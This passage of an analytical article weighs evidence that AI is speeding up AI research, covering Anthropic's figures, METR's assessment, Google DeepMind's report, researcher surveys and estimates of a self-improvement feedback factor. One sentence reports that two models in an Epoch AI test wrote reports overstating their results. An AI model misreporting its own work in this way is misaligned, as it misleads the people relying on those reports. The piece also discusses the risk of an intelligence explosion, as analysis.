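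The answer hardly changes if code and other work are poor substitutes for each other. Researchers would then have moved much of their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding at least 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. The time they saved would still raise their total output about 2.75-fold.

Faster researchers also need chips for experiments. Kwa uses a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that research progress rises with researchers' speed to the power of 0.55 if the chip supply stays the same. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* adds another step by attributing about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. The table combines the steps.

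| What increases | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code merged per person | 8 times |
| A researcher's output | 2.8 times |
| Pace of progress in algorithms | 1.8 times |
| Pace at which models improve | 1.5 times |

Redwood Research also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would change the last figure to about 1.2 or 1.7. But with any of these exponents, an eightfold increase in code is compatible with less than a doubling in the pace of progress.

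### Anthropic's figures on its own work

The eightfold figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Claude's share of merged code rose from low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% by May 2026. Anthropic gives the baseline for the eightfold increase as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another, although output was already climbing in 2025. It warns that the increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

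One reason is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it used to be, Kwa's estimate of the increase in researchers' output falls to about two times. People also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for watching their experiments run. Kwa still thinks coding agents have probably more than doubled researchers' output, and gives 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate.

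Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

Redwood Research doubted that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It guessed, with low confidence, that AI was as useful as a 1.55-times speed-up of that kind, which would make models improve only about 1.2 times as fast. The 4-times and 1.55-times figures may measure different things. An engineer might need four times as long to do this week's tasks without AI, but would have chosen different tasks if AI weren't available.

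People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but thought it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) believes AI now speeds such developers up, but has only very weak evidence of how much. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. Developers had also become reluctant to work without AI.

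Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. When METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed their work, the median answers were that they worked three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR (2026) also criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

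Nobody outside Anthropic had audited the June figures, which appeared days after the company filed to go public, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. A company in that position has reason both to look productive and to avoid alarming regulators, so we can't assume its errors all go in one direction.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and it limited the conclusion to well-specified tasks.

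The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't account for uncertainty about how to do the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of doing it gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

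Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published because it includes newer models that the public hasn't seen. Someone following only public releases could therefore notice an acceleration months late.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that means AI has raised it to about 1.8 times its former level. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

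It reports with confidence that training compute didn't start growing faster. This matters because *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, from Forecasting AI Futures, had suggested that an unusually large training run might explain Mythos Preview's strong results in the spring.

Another explanation is a change in method. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because developers had started to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But the first ones appeared about a year before October 2025, so they can't easily explain why Anthropic's progress sped up again after that date. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which could exaggerate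 the change.

Staff gave far higher figures. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double their estimate from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated these quick answers as very weak evidence. If we took them literally, Redwood Research's formula would imply that models were improving almost three times as fast.

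People were still directing the research. Staff told METR that AI sped them up mainly as an assistant, though there were signs that it might soon contribute more by itself. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

Readers can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating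 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

There were also smaller problems. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. It also offered a job to one member of METR's team during the project. The member declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR took no payment, but it depends on companies for access and says it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions.

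In August, Anthropic announced that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. METR's access made more detail public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. A factor of two is Anthropic's own warning threshold, and METR judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it in July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

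### Google DeepMind and the role of computing power

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own work had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

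The following month, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains in an interview, which The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both statements could be true. If good ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a lot just to keep progress at its old pace. But Kavukcuoglu gave no figure, while the October report was based on measurements, so his remark is weak evidence of an acceleration.

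Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that algorithms had contributed more than computing power to the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders had usually overestimated their training compute.

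If Kaplan is right, Redwood Research's two-thirds figure may be too low, and faster research would have a larger effect. If algorithms account for 90% of progress, for example, researchers who work four times as fast would make models improve about 2.0 times as fast instead of 1.75. But Kaplan's account doesn't show how much of the algorithmic progress came from AI and how much from people. He also thinks computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research.

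### Testing AI as a researcher

Experiments can show which parts of research AI does well. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The task has a fixed goal and every attempt gets a clear score, so a model can keep trying things until something works.

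Anthropic also gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. Each attempt was scored on how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

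Inventing a method that works beyond the test is harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to find a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and that neither model had seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention. This is only one task, but it is close to what an AI would have to do to drive algorithmic progress by itself.

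*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues, found a similar weakness in July 2026. They gave agents two research questions that people had studied without yet publishing their findings. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

Models' judgement seems to be improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions in 51% of comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's in 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly,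 this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise between models is more informative, although it depends on Claude being a fair judge.

These results fit METR's description of AI as mainly an assistant. If AI can build and run experiments but people must still choose the important ones and check the conclusions, their work limits the speed-up, as in the 100-day project.

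### What researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and non-profits in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but sixteen expressed some technical doubt about explosive growth.

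Most researchers at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automating their work through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student pointed out that even experts struggle to recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, which makes it hard to train a model to do so.

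Both groups had reasons to be biased. Company researchers see new models first, but people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also need to impress investors. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot. The sample also wasn't random, because Field and colleagues chose which 182 people to invite, and some of those who agreed had published on the subject. The study is therefore better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

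A year later, more than 20 researchers warned publicly that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that they cited a rise in the share of research and development work that AI did with only light supervision, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They tentatively extrapolated that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

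Even after that striking rise, the level is still low. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that Hinton, Bengio and colleagues called an explosion far from certain, and listed limited computing power, slow training runs and diminishing returns among the things that could prevent one. They asked governments to require reporting and independent evaluation, and to prepare ways of pausing the work, because there might be little time to act once an explosion began.

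People still draw very different conclusions from the same evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that naively extrapolating METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam, who gave a low estimate of the loop's strength two months before METR's assessment, expects diminishing returns to prevent a runaway.

Redwood Research had said in advance that if AI really made Anthropic's employees four times as fast at everything, its median estimate for the arrival of AI that automates coding would fall from four years away to about 1.3. By Redwood Research's formula, the 1.8-fold speed-up from AI implied by METR's figures would require employees to be about 4.2 times as fast. So if METR is right, something close to what Redwood Research thought very unlikely in the spring had happened by October. The formula may be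 wrong, but a sceptic who accepts METR's result should still change their view.

### What the data imply about k

We can estimate the reinvestment factor, k, from these figures using Cunningham and colleagues' method. For the table, we again assume that the speed-up accumulated over the same 16-point rise in the Epoch AI index, but we now raise the speed-up to the power of 0.55 to account for a fixed supply of chips.

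| How much faster AI makes researchers | Increase in research effort | k if r = 1 | k if r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.3 times | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 2.5 times (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.7 times | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 4 times (Anthropic staff's median estimate) | 2.1 times | 0.31 | 0.65 |

All of these are below 1. The highest, 0.65, was 1.18 before we allowed for the fixed supply of chips.

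METR's assessment gives a somewhat higher figure on the simplest reading. A settled loop multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − k), so a 1.8-fold speed-up from AI would mean a k of about 0.44, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would mean roughly 0.2 to 0.6, if AI's share is 80% throughout.

But the loop probably hasn't settled down, so an average over the past year could overstate or understate k. Suppose AI made researchers four times as fast overnight and then never improved again. Progress would jump, but k would be zero because further improvements would add nothing to research effort. If instead each new model helps researchers much more than the last, k could already be higher than the average suggests. The doubling of staff estimates within a few months and the rise in lightly supervised work both suggest this, though neither measures progress.

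To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how much each new model adds to research output when staff and chips stay the same. Google DeepMind's steady index suggests the effect there is still small. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic that would help narrow the range there, but the company redacted them along with other evidence.
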